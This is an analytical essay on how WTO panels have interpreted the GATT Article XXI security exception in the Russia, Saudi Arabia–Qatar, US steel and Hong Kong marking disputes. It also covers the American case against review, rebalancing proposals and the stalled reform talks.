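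The same study defends the ruling as law. It considers a stricter test borrowed from Article XX, under which a panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It concedes that this test is hard to apply to Article XXI, which, unlike Article XX, contains the words "which it considers". It concludes that the panel's reasoning "failed economic scrutiny" but stayed within the legal design of the clause. A panel could still have examined the coaches and the pipes more closely without deciding whether the measures were necessary, since good faith already forbids a state to pass off trade interests as security interests.

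### Reactions to the result

Neither side appealed, although the Appellate Body could still hear appeals in April 2019. Interfax-Ukraine's *Economy Ministry working group recommends refraining from appeal to WTO* reports that a group of Ukrainian officials recommended against appealing because they concluded that parts of the report were good for Ukraine's trade interests and for other disputes. Ukraine had lost the case but obtained a ruling that Russia could not declare its own measures beyond review. The United States, which as a third party had no right to appeal, called the report "seriously flawed" and "unpersuasive", according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling `Seriously Flawed’* (2019).

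The panel rejected Russia's argument that the panel had no jurisdiction. Interfax-Ukraine reports that Russia's economy ministry nevertheless welcomed the decision as a precise account of members' rights to protect their national security. The ministry was already thinking of Russia's next case, a complaint against the United States, which was citing national security to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

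## How did later panels apply the test, and what came of their rulings?

WTO panels have ruled on security exceptions in three more matters since 2019, and each time they rejected at least part of the security claim. Saudi Arabia lost one and the United States lost two, and they appealed each ruling to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. Neither government appears to have changed a measure because of a ruling.

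### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism and extremism. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt also cut ties. Two months later a pirate service called beoutQ began operating in Saudi Arabia. It streamed content from beIN, a Doha-based sports broadcaster, and sold its own subscriptions and set-top boxes. In October 2018 Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, whose Article 73 repeats Article XXI's security exception.

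Qatar had two main complaints. First, beIN could not sue because no Saudi lawyer it approached would take its case. After the break, Saudi Arabia had adopted what Qatar called "anti-sympathy measures", which put lawyers at legal risk if they helped Qataris. Second, the Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ, although the agreement requires criminal penalties for piracy on a commercial scale. The panel found that both broke the agreement, so the result depended on whether the security exception applied.

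Saudi Arabia refused any contact with Qatar, even in the proceedings, so the panel had to pass documents between them through the WTO's secretariat and let each side ignore the other's questions. But both sides accepted the 2019 panel's reading of the exception. The panel's June 2020 report, which Weiler and colleagues reprint in part, condensed that reading into four steps (paragraph 7.242): whether there was an emergency, whether the state acted during it, whether it had articulated its essential security interests, and whether its measures passed the plausibility test.

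Saudi Arabia argued that cutting all ties was the "ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Qatar replied that a state cannot create an emergency by breaking off relations and then use that emergency to justify the break. Japan, a third party, called the Saudi argument "circular reasoning". The panel answered that it was relying on several facts together, including that other governments had taken similar steps and that Saudi Arabia had repeatedly accused Qatar of supporting terrorism. It took no position on whether the accusations were true, because they showed how bad relations were either way. This answers only part of Qatar's objection, since Saudi Arabia made the accusations as well as the break. The better answer is that a complete break is rare and harms the state that makes it, yet several governments made one at the same time.

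Saudi Arabia described its essential security interests as protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar thought this much too vague for a situation so far from war. The panel replied that the requirement to state these interests was "not a particularly onerous one", because its main purpose is to give the panel something to compare the measures with. The panel hardly applied the sliding scale from the 2019 ruling and accepted a single phrase about terrorism as sufficient.

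The panel reached different results for the two measures on the plausibility test. It found that the anti-sympathy measures passed (paragraphs 7.284 to 7.288). Saudi Arabia's policy was to end all contact between Saudis and Qataris. It had banned Qataris from entering the country and expelled those already there, so it was not implausible that it would also keep them away from Saudi lawyers and courts. Saudi news outlets had announced the anti-sympathy measures the day after the break, and Qatar itself had argued that they worked together with the travel ban.

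The failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass the test (paragraphs 7.289 to 7.293). Prosecuting a pirate inside Saudi Arabia would not have required any Saudi official to deal with a Qatari. Like beIN, the European football association UEFA and the BBC's production arm were being hurt by the piracy, and both had already sent the authorities evidence. Nothing connected the lack of prosecutions to the decisions of June 2017. Brazil, another third party, said it could not see how tolerating a copyright pirate would protect any country's essential security.

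This is the only time a measure has failed the plausibility test. The panel reached this result by examining each measure separately, which the 2019 panel had not done with Russia's detour and its ban on dutiable goods. The standard was still lenient, because the panel compared the measures with Saudi Arabia's policy of ending contact and never asked whether ending contact protects anyone from terrorism. A state with a sweeping policy therefore has more room to justify its measures than a state with a narrow one.

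Saudi Arabia also did little to support its own defence. It declined to address Qatar's factual claims, so it never gave a security reason for not acting against beoutQ. If it had argued that ruining a Qatari broadcaster would put pressure on Qatar, the panel would have had to decide whether economic pressure on an adversary counts as protection, a question the 2019 panel left open.

### American tariffs on steel and aluminium

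WTO panels also heard challenges to the American tariffs that Russia's economy ministry had in mind in 2019, but they ruled on other countries' complaints first. In March 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security.

Two Commerce Department reports had made the case for the tariffs. According to *Trade: US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022), the steel report argued that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel, that imports were closing American mills, and that the remaining mills might not be able to meet demand in a national emergency. It blamed a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity, led by China, and recommended restrictions strong enough to let American producers run at about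 80% of capacity. The government later exempted some countries, agreed quotas with Argentina, Brazil and South Korea, and for a time doubled the duty on Turkish steel to 50%.

China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint. On 9 December 2022 four panels, all made up of the same three people, ruled in their favour. The duties exceeded the tariff ceilings the United States had promised, and the exemptions favoured some WTO members over others. The United States relied on Article XXI, but the panels found that it had not taken the measures in time of war or other emergency in international relations.

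According to Kobayashi (小林) in *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese case note on China's complaint, the panel defined war as a conflict between states marked by the use of force. An emergency in international relations has to be at least comparable to war in gravity, and the measure has to be linked to it in time. The panel found that the glut of steel was not grave enough to meet this standard.

In the case brought by China, the United States submitted as some of its evidence a communiqué from the 2018 G7 summit and a statement by the chair of that year's ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Both described excess capacity as a serious problem, but they covered it among many other economic topics and called for governments to cooperate on it. The WTO panel concluded that the evidence did not establish the kind of impact on international relations that the clause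 requires. Governments that respond to a problem with a joint forum and a communiqué are not close to war over it. The Commerce Department's own report had also called the excess capacity "chronic", a word that does not usually describe an emergency.

The US steel tariffs failed because a panel decides objectively whether a listed circumstance exists. The panels did not have to doubt that the United States sincerely regarded its steel industry as a security interest, or that tariffs would help it. The Commerce Department had explained both coherently, and the tariffs might well have passed the plausibility test. If panels could review only a state's good faith, the United States would probably have won.

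The panel on China's complaint did not expressly rely on either earlier ruling, as Kobayashi notes, but it reached similar conclusions about its power to review and the meaning of the clause. Unlike the 2019 panel, it followed the usual order and considered Article XXI only after finding the breaches. It also used war as its benchmark for an emergency, whereas the 2019 panel's list had included "heightened tension". Earlier WTO reports do not bind later panels, and a panel that considers the question afresh and finds that it can review security claims supports the 2019 ruling somewhat more than a citation would have.

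### Hong Kong's "Made in China" labels

Hong Kong is a separate customs territory and a WTO member in its own right. In July 2020, after China had imposed a national security law on the city, President Trump declared that it was no longer autonomous enough to be treated differently from the mainland. The United States then required goods imported from Hong Kong to be marked "China". Hong Kong complained to the WTO, and the panel issued its report, *United States – Origin Marking Requirement*, on 21 December 2022, twelve days after the steel rulings. The panel found that the rule treated Hong Kong's products less favourably than those of other countries, contrary to Article IX of the GATT.

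The panel agreed with its predecessors that Article XXI(b) is only partly self-judging, then worked out its own definition of an emergency. The clause is equally authoritative in English, French and Spanish. The French and Spanish versions refer to "grave international tension", and the panel's French dictionary defined tension as the state of something that threatens to break. The panel read the three versions together and compared the result with war, which it called the ultimate breakdown of relations. It concluded in paragraph 7.306 that an emergency is a state of affairs "of the utmost gravity", in effect "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states" or other international actors.

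This is stricter than the 2019 definition in that heightened tension is not enough unless relations have nearly broken down. But it is looser in two ways. The 2019 panel required an emergency to raise defence, military or public order interests, while the Hong Kong panel expected that it normally would but refused to make this a condition (paragraph 7.301). The Hong Kong panel also said that the emergency can arise between other countries, as when war in Europe affected the United States before 1941 (paragraph 7.297).

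The panel compared its approach to a thermometer. Relations between states range from friendly to broken, and a panel measures where they are in that range, whatever caused them to deteriorate (paragraphs 7.308 to 7.311). Most political tensions, even serious ones, fall well short of a breakdown. The further a situation is from war, the more the state invoking the exception has to explain why relations are close to breaking down (paragraph 7.312).

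The United States argued that the erosion of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong was an emergency in itself. As evidence, it submitted its own laws and reports, statements by American officials, a statement on press freedom by 21 governments, and many newspaper articles. Canada shared the United States' concerns. The European Union, which had itself restricted some exports to Hong Kong, thought there were significant signs of an emergency.

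The panel accepted that many governments were highly concerned, but most of the evidence was about events in Hong Kong, and the panel was looking for effects on international relations. The United States' own documents weakened its case. The State Department reported in 2021 that the two sides still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. Congress had passed sanctions over Hong Kong in 2020 but had expressly excluded import restrictions on goods. Trade continued largely as before, and Hong Kong's goods faced the same tariffs as they had under the old label. The United States had suspended its extradition treaty and tightened some export controls. But nobody had cut diplomatic or economic relations, as Saudi Arabia had with Qatar, and there was no armed conflict, as there was between Russia and Ukraine. The panel therefore found no emergency and did not go on to the chapeau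 (paragraphs 7.353 to 7.361).

A rule meant to limit trade restrictions shouldn't reward the most drastic ones, but defining an emergency by the state of relations does. The United States lost partly because it had reacted with restraint, while Saudi Arabia proved its emergency largely by cutting all ties with Qatar. A government that wants to be safe under Article XXI would do better to break off relations than to require a label on some goods. In the panel's defence, it looked at the conduct of several governments, and what governments do is better evidence than what they say.

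Panels have now defined an emergency in three ways. The 2020 panel followed the 2019 one, and the two 2022 reports each gave their own definition. All three would probably produce the same results in the cases decided so far, but they might differ on American limits on chip exports to China, where defence interests are obviously involved but the two countries still have embassies and a great deal of trade. The 2019 panel might call that heightened tension, while the Hong Kong panel would ask whether relations had nearly broken down.

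| Ruling | Circumstance invoked | Element that decided the case | Outcome | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Emergency: conflict with Ukraine since 2014 | Emergency existed, and the measures passed the plausibility test | Russia's restrictions justified | None required; WTO members adopted the report |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) | Emergency: break with Qatar since June 2017 | Plausibility test, applied to each measure separately | Denial of lawyers justified; failure to prosecute beoutQ not justified | Saudi Arabia appealed; the two states settled and ended the dispute in April 2022 |
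| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (2022) | Emergency: global excess capacity | No emergency | Tariffs not justified | The United States appealed and kept the tariffs |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | Emergency: events in Hong Kong | No emergency | Marking rule not justified | The United States appealed and refused to drop the rule |

### What the losing governments did

The United States rejected the steel rulings within hours. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative, said in a USTR (2022) statement that the United States "strongly rejects the flawed interpretation and conclusions" of the panels. *WTO Says Trump's Metals Tariffs Broke Rules as US Rejects Findings* reports that Hodge also said the WTO had failed to stop Chinese overcapacity and was now suggesting that the United States "must stand idly by". This is a fair complaint about the WTO's weakness on industrial subsidies,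 but it describes a long-running economic problem, as the panels found.

The United States responded even more plainly to the Hong Kong ruling. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on Hong Kong goods* quotes Hodge as saying that the country "does not intend to remove the marking requirement" because of the ruling.

The United States appealed the ruling in Norway's case on 26 January 2023. In its notice of appeal, it described national security issues as political matters "not susceptible to review" at the WTO (United States, 2023). It also appealed the Hong Kong ruling, according to the trade news site metaljunction.

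WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the winners could not ask for permission to retaliate. In July 2026, three and a half years later, USTR's *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* still listed Norway's dispute as pending.

Saudi Arabia had done the same in 2020. It later resumed diplomatic relations with Qatar, and in April 2022 Qatar told the WTO that the two had agreed to end the dispute and that it would not seek adoption of the report. The wider reconciliation is a much more likely explanation for the settlement than the ruling, though the ruling may have given Qatar some leverage.

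WTO members have therefore adopted only the 2019 report, in which the invoking state won. Panels have been willing to reject weak security claims, even from the most powerful member, but no member has yet been under a binding WTO ruling to withdraw a measure because its security claim failed. There is also no recorded case of a state withdrawing a measure because a panel had rejected its security defence, so we don't know whether the United States would have complied with a final ruling.

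The countries that got relief from the steel tariffs did so by bargaining. The law-firm note *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* reports that the European Union, Canada and Mexico withdrew their complaints after reaching agreements with the United States. Complaints by Russia and India were still pending when the note appeared. The WTO's *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (2023) recorded a settlement of India's complaint that August. Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, says the Biden administration used the tariffs to extract quotas from trading partners, under which a limited amount of metal enters at a lower duty. A tariff that a government will trade away for a quota looks more like a bargaining chip than protection against an emergency, although a government can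 have honest security reasons for easing tariffs on its allies.

In 2025 the second Trump administration ended the country exemptions and quota deals and raised the tariffs on steel and aluminum to 50% for most countries.

Some countries retaliated without waiting for permission, and panels ruled against them. China had put extra duties of 15% to 25% on American goods in response to the steel tariffs. Reuters reported in 2023 that a panel had found these duties contrary to WTO rules. China had argued that the American tariffs were really safeguards, which are temporary protection against a surge of imports. Affected exporters may respond to safeguards with duties of their own. The 2022 steel panels had already rejected that description, holding that the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. The American security claim therefore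 failed as a defence but still kept the tariffs outside the safeguard rules, which include the right to retaliate. The United States brought a similar complaint against Turkey's extra duties, and the panel's report, the WTO's *Turkey – Additional Duties on Certain Products from the United States* (2023), came out in December 2023.

### The Appellate Body blockade

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal and has none. Appointments require consensus, so one government can block them. The United States did so for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the proposal to fill the seats came back for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented it for 132 members. The United States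 again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had gone beyond the WTO agreements by creating new rights and obligations. It said it had identified 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019.

The US blockade of appointments to the Appellate Body has made the security rulings much easier to ignore, but it is not a response to them. The United States had objected to the body long before any panel ruled on Article XXI, and the body stopped hearing appeals eight months after the 2019 report.

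As a substitute, some members have agreed to take appeals against each other to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, so a security ruling between two participants could become final. The United States does not take part, so the arrangement would not have helped Norway or Hong Kong. WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final without an appeal, but this would need American consent.

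### Security claims in the current tariff disputes

Since December 2022, no panel appears to have decided whether a security exception justified a measure. The disputes over the Chinese and Turkish duties concerned retaliation for the steel tariffs, and neither country defended its duties on security grounds.

Brazil brought the newest dispute over American tariffs. The United States has imposed a duty of 25% on most Brazilian products after one investigation, and a further 12.5% after another, into forced labour. Both investigations were under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. Consultations failed in September 2026, and Brazil first requested a panel at the November meeting. The United States objected, saying that Brazilian policies harm it and that the duties address these longstanding concerns. No security argument appears in the WTO summary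 of the meeting, though the summary is not a complete record.

The United States could still plead Article XXI, because the American law behind a tariff does not determine which defence it may raise at the WTO. It has not yet had to file a defence, but it cannot block a panel on its own if Brazil repeats its request. To rely on Article XXI, it would have to identify a circumstance listed there, and a dispute over Brazil's trade policies looks even less like an emergency than a global glut of steel. If the panel rejected the plea, the United States could again appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

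## Is the United States right that security claims cannot be reviewed?

The United States lost both of the security disputes it defended before WTO panels in 2022, and it has never accepted that the panels had the power to decide them. It argues that when a state invokes Article XXI, a panel can only record that it has done so. This is partly right, because a trade panel is badly placed to decide what a country needs for its safety. The 2019 panel mostly left that decision to Russia. The American argument is much weaker when applied to whether one of the circumstances listed in Article XXI exists, such as a war.

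### The wording of the clause

The fullest version of the argument is in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), which condenses the American submissions in Norway's case against the steel tariffs. The United States reads everything after the word "action" in Article XXI(b), from "which it considers necessary" to the end of each subparagraph, as a single relative clause. It argues that because the state does the considering, the state decides everything in the clause, including whether there is an emergency. On its view, if a panel could review any part of the clause, the clause would protect the action that the panel considers necessary.

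The United States supports this by comparing Article XXI with other WTO rules. Several exceptions in Article XX cover measures "necessary" for some aim, without the words "it considers", and panels do review necessity there. Article 26.1 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, on non-violation complaints, is an even better comparison. It applies only where the complaining party "considers" the measure compatible with WTO rules and a panel or the Appellate Body reaches the same conclusion. This suggests that when members wanted a panel to check what a party considers, they said so in the text.

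Both comparisons show that the state decides whatever the word "considers" applies to. But they don't show how much it applies to, which is what the two sides disagree about. The 2019 panel let the state alone decide what is necessary, so the word has an effect even under the panel's reading.

Norway answered that paragraph (b) sets two separate conditions: the state must consider the action necessary, and the action must fit one of the listed circumstances. Suppose a lease allows "any repair which the tenant considers necessary for safety, carried out between nine and five". The tenant decides which repairs safety requires, but not whether they were done during those hours. "Taken in time of war" works the same way, because it describes the action.

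The United States agrees that these words describe the action, because "taken" cannot sensibly describe interests. It says that the drafters departed from normal English usage in subparagraph (iii). This concession is awkward for its argument, because if the phrase about war describes the action directly, it most naturally reads as a separate condition, not as part of what the country "considers necessary". The American reading is easier to accept for the subparagraphs on nuclear materials and arms, which could describe the interests mentioned just before them. But recent disputes have mostly been about emergencies, which fall under subparagraph (iii), where the American reading has the least grammatical support.

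The 2019 panel rejected this reading mainly because it thought a list that each state applies for itself would limit nothing. The United States replies that the list guides governments and might lead one not to invoke the exception. It adds that a treaty term can have meaning without an arbitral body testing whether states comply with it. That is true, and much of international law has no court to enforce it. But WTO members gave panels compulsory jurisdiction over the GATT, with no stated exception for Article XXI. The United States also argued that a state need not identify which subparagraph it relies on. A list seems to offer a government little guidance if the government doesn't have to cite it and nobody may check how it is applied.

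The drafting history partly supports the United States. Leddy, the American delegate, told the July 1947 meeting that in times of war nobody would question a member's right "to determine for itself" what its security interests are. This supports letting each state define its own security interests, but Leddy was assuming that there was a war. The United States also objects that the 2019 panel relied on private minutes of the American delegation. It says such papers do not count as negotiating history under the Vienna Convention, the treaty that sets out how to interpret treaties. The objection is reasonable because other governments cannot have agreed to something they never saw. However, the panel had already reached its conclusion from the text and used the minutes to confirm it. Excluding them would remove some evidence against the American reading but would not add support for it.

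### Which governments have agreed

The United States says that it has held this view for more than 70 years and that many members have shared it. Johnson calls the first claim "at best, a self-serving reinterpretation of history", given the American role in drafting the GATT. The second claim is easier to support. Britain took a similar line in the Czechoslovak dispute of 1949. Ghana did so in 1961 when defending its boycott of Portuguese goods, and the European Communities, Canada and Australia came close to it during the Falklands war in 1982. In Russia – Traffic in Transit, which ended in 2019, Russia made the full argument and the United States supported it as a third party.

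Governments have mostly taken this position when defending their own measures or those of an ally, and several have since changed their position. The European Union argued for review in Ukraine's case against Russia. Russia itself filed a complaint against the American steel tariffs, and that complaint could hardly succeed if a panel had to accept the American security claim without review. The complaint was still undecided when METI, Japan's trade ministry, published an account of the steel disputes.

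The European Union has also struggled to be consistent. In July 2026, Russia asked for a panel on the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. The EU (2026) objected and told the Dispute Settlement Body that it had "effectively suspended" its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. It did not claim that a panel would lack jurisdiction.

The practice of governments can settle what a treaty means if it shows that they agree, but here they disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier positions.

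The United States also points to the many bilateral and regional trade agreements that leave security to each government. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Is the U.S. Going to Propose Security Exception Reforms?* notes that several of them, including the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, have an arguably broader exception than the GATT's. That agreement keeps the words "it considers necessary" but drops the GATT's list of circumstances. Like the point about Article 26.1, this can be used against the United States, because it shows that governments could write a clause leaving everything to the state when they wanted one.

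### Can a trade body judge security?

One argument for the US position is that trade specialists in Geneva lack the information and standing to assess threats. In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, USTR wrote that the organisation has "no competence on security matters". Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues point out that what counts as a threat depends on a country's resources and its tolerance for risk, so a threat from St. Kitts and Nevis might worry Grenada but not the United States. They also note that the same measure can serve security or protect domestic producers. A panel that second-guessed governments on such questions would often get them wrong.

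But this argument is mostly about interests and necessity. Whether two countries are at war is a different question, which outsiders regularly answer.

The United States made a similar distinction in the December 2025 paper. It has long complained that WTO members can claim easier terms by declaring themselves developing countries. Some members evidently replied that the United States wants to declare its own security exceptions in the same way. In a footnote, USTR answers that development "is a term reflecting measurable criteria", while security depends on subjective assessments that only the member can make. It lists three: which interests concern security, which of those are essential, and which measures are necessary to protect them. All three come from the chapeau. The list does not include the existence of a war or an emergency, which looks more like something with measurable criteria.

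The competence argument is stronger against the Hong Kong ruling, in which the panel judged how badly relations between governments had deteriorated. Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says* reports that María Pagán, the American ambassador to the WTO, responded that the organisation lacks the competence to assess its members' foreign relations. She also objected that the 2022 rulings seemed to forbid a state from acting until "irreparable damage" had occurred, as if deterrence and preparedness did not matter.

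That second objection is a good one, and the clause only partly addresses it. Nuclear materials, arms and military supplies have their own subparagraphs, so a state can restrict trade in them in peacetime. An emergency can also arise between other countries, as the Hong Kong panel accepted. But a state cannot easily protect a civilian industry for years in case of a war that nobody yet expects. The drafters may have set that limit in the wrong place, but Leddy told the Dutch delegate that they meant to set one.

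### Sovereignty and consent

In its March 2026 reform paper, the United States describes protecting essential security as each country's "sovereign right and responsibility". A government that misjudges a threat is accountable to its own people, unlike the three panellists reviewing its decision. This is a good reason for panels to defer to governments, particularly on whether a measure is necessary.

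Sovereignty is a poor reason to deny panels any role, because states also exercise it when they accept limits on what they may do. WTO members agreed to keep tariffs under certain ceilings and to let panels decide whether they had done so. If each member could end these obligations just by citing security, the others would have received very little in return for their own promises. The usual reply is that governments restrained themselves for much of the GATT's history, as the chairman hoped in 1947. But they were then unsure whether a panel might one day review them, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave if they knew that no panel could.

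Poorer countries face this temptation too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments gave national security as a reason in 95 notices of technical trade rules in 2024, and 66 of these came from low- and lower-middle-income countries. Filing such a notice does not invoke Article XXI, but the figures suggest that many governments might use an exception that they alone could judge.

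### Is review futile?

The United States argues that litigation is pointless because no state would withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security, whatever a panel ruled. Unlike the other arguments, this is a prediction about what governments will do.

The claim that governments won't give up measures they consider essential to their security is hard to disprove. If a government withdraws a measure, we can always say that it never thought the measure essential. A useful test has to look at measures that governments have called essential, and they have given up some of those. Sweden dropped most of its footwear quotas in 1977 under pressure from other GATT members. The United States defended its steel and aluminium tariffs as essential, but lifted them for Canada and Mexico as part of a deal that settled the two countries' WTO complaints. METI records that they settled in May 2019,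 four months after the WTO had composed the panels.

No panel had ruled, so these governments were responding to pressure and bargaining. The American and Saudi responses to losing suggest that rulings themselves may make no difference. But the sample is very small, and the American blockade of the Appellate Body kept all of those rulings from becoming binding. The United States therefore can't fairly cite those responses as proof that binding rulings would fail.

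A ruling can also be useful when the losing government keeps its measure. The winner can normally retaliate, so other governments know that they risk retaliation if they call a tariff a security measure. At most, the futility argument shows that members should expect compensation or retaliation more often than compliance, and the United States has at times proposed handling disputes on that basis.

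### Rebalancing

Under rebalancing, a state keeps its security measure and the countries that the measure harms get something in return. They can seek this through a non-violation complaint, which requires them to show that they lost a benefit, but not that the measure breaks a rule.

Suppose country A has promised to charge no more than 5% duty on steel, and country B sells A $400 million of steel a year. A cites its security and raises the duty to 30%. B's sales fall to $240 million, a loss of $160 million a year. An arbitrator only has to establish the size of that loss, not whether A faces an emergency.

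A might then offer compensation by cutting its duties on other goods, such as fish and furniture, until B sells A $160 million more of them. If they can't agree on compensation, B may withdraw concessions of its own. Suppose B imports $800 million of machinery from A at a 4% duty, and each extra percentage point reduces those imports by $8 million. B can then raise the duty by 20 points, to 24%.

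| | B's exports to A | A's exports to B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the steel duty | $400 million | $800 million |
| After A raises it | $240 million | $800 million |
| After B withdraws concessions | $240 million | $640 million |

Each country has now lost $160 million of exports. This restores the balance between them, but both trade less and their consumers pay more, so compensation is better when A will agree to it. If B had won an ordinary complaint and A had refused to comply, B could have withdrawn about the same amount. With rebalancing, however, nobody declares A's measure illegal or tells A to remove it.

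This remedy has good historical support, beginning with Leddy's assurance to Australia in 1947. According to USTR, a working party of Australia, India, Mexico and the United States explained early in 1948 that a security measure could be entirely consistent with the ITO charter and still take away other members' benefits, and that those members should then be able to complain about the loss. But the working party was discussing action in wartime or another international emergency, so we can't infer from its explanation who decides whether there is one.

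Under the present rules, rebalancing is very hard to obtain. No non-violation complaint has ever succeeded at the WTO. CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing*, by two authors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why:

- The complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the concession. Article XXI dates from 1947 and Section 232 from 1962, so the United States could argue that its trading partners had fair warning.
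- The remedy may be weaker than in an ordinary case. The rules call for a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" and do not mention retaliation. The trade lawyer Simon Lester concludes that retaliation is probably unavailable, while the legal scholar Nicolas Lamp thinks that a complainant could still reach it through the ordinary compliance procedure.
- A panel must first determine that the measure does not conflict with the agreement.

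The last obstacle is Article 26.1, which the United States quotes in support of its reading of "considers". The article requires a panel hearing a non-violation complaint to determine that the measure doesn't conflict with the GATT. For a tariff above the promised ceiling, the panel would have to decide whether Article XXI justifies it, which is the argument that rebalancing was supposed to avoid. The complainant could even lose its non-violation complaint because the panel found that the tariff violated the GATT.

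Countries that skip the procedure and retaliate on their own are no better off. China retaliated against the American steel tariffs, and a panel ruled against it in August 2023. USTR (2023) welcomed that report for recognising that the tariffs "are security measures". The United States apparently did not object to a panel characterising its security measures when the result was favourable.

Fixing these problems would not address another concern in the CSIS paper, that rebalancing would teach governments that it is "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". That is a fair worry if the alternative is a working system of review. But the United States has lost twice under the present system and faced no consequences through the WTO, so rebalancing would be an improvement if it reliably imposed some.

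The more serious weakness is that the harm retaliation does to A depends on which country retaliates. Suppose a small country C sells A $20 million of goods, and A's security measure cuts that by $8 million. C may withdraw $8 million of trade concessions in return, but A would barely notice, and C's own people would pay more for imports they need. Nicaragua was in an even weaker position after the American embargo of 1985.

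### The American proposal for an authoritative interpretation

Since 2023 the United States has tried to establish through negotiation that security claims cannot be reviewed, a position that panels have rejected. At a January 2023 meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, it announced that it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, a decision by the members that fixes what the provision means. Kho and colleagues describe this question as a key sticking point in the talks on repairing dispute settlement. In July 2024 the United States also withheld support from a draft agreement on electronic commerce, partly because the draft's security clause simply incorporated the one in the GATT.

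The U.S. proposal came in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reproduces the text. Under the proposal, each WTO member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel "shall not review" the member's claim and would only note it in its report.

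In return, the proposal offered a workable form of rebalancing. The complainant would agree not to challenge the security claim, and the invoking state would agree not to contest the non-violation complaint, as long as the complainant had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would set an amount, and the complainant could then suspend tariff concessions worth that much. This would avoid all three obstacles. The blog post described the proposal as close to its author's own recommendations, but raised the question of whether a government that invoked security so often was ready for all the arbitrations that might follow.

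The Trump administration has repeated only half of the bargain. Its December 2025 paper asked for a "shared understanding" that would prevent second-guessing of security decisions. The March 2026 paper repeats the interpretation in almost the same terms. Under that interpretation, the member decides whether its action is necessary and whether the listed circumstances exist, and the panel notes that the member has invoked the exception. The section on security doesn't mention rebalancing. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the offer of rebalancing still stands. If it doesn't, other members would give up review and get nothing in return.

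The proposal also faces a legal difficulty. Three-quarters of the members can adopt an interpretation under Article IX of the WTO Agreement, but they may not use one to get around the procedure for amending the treaty. An interpretation that leaves panels nothing to apply in the listed circumstances closely resembles an amendment. In practice, members decide by consensus, so a single member could block it.

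*MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026), which sets out WTO members' positions before the March ministerial conference in Cameroon, reports that China and the African Group disagree with the United States. Both complain that governments increasingly use security claims to justify protectionism, and both want multilateral rules to control such claims strictly. Britain, which once said that every country must be its own judge, now takes a middle position and wants a solution that satisfies everyone. For many developing countries, the priority is restoring a working appeal court, because they have little other protection against large economies.

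The EU has been more ambiguous. In its January 2026 paper, it accepted that a reformed system should accommodate different "security preferences", but it also wanted effective dispute settlement open to members of every size. MLex's *EU renews calls for WTO reforms on rules, governance, state intervention* (2026) reports that the EU's July papers propose examining whether existing rules leave enough room for economic security. That might lead to a wider exception, but it is not a request to abolish review.

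China's position is closer to rebalancing than its opposition to the United States suggests. *China Leans Towards Reforming WTO's National Security Exception*, published in The Geopolitics, describes an earlier Chinese proposal for clearer limits on the exception, stricter notification, and a right for members to take remedial measures if another member's misuse of the exception harmed them. This right resembles what the United States offered in 2024, except that it would apply only to misuse, which somebody would have to establish.

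The Yaoundé conference settled none of this. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that ministers agreed on neither a declaration nor a work plan for reform. The security proposal was only a small part of the disagreement. The Centre for European Reform (2026) suggests that a quarrel over electronic commerce may have been the immediate cause of the meeting's failure, but that the deeper disputes included the American challenge to equal treatment of trading partners.

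In June 2026 WTO members appointed ambassadors to lead talks on decision-making, development, fair competition and "foundational issues". None of these talks is specifically about security, and dispute settlement reform has a separate process that has barely restarted. The EU said in July that the conditions for resuming it had not improved. In September, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), members agreed that they first needed to relearn the system's history and what they had discussed in earlier rounds. They aim for some result on the wider reforms at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

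## How have other courts reviewed security clauses?

Judges and arbitrators outside the WTO have reviewed security claims since the 1980s. Their scrutiny has depended mostly on whether the treaty contained words like "it considers". They checked little more than the state's good faith when the treaty included such words, and otherwise decided for themselves what the state's security required.

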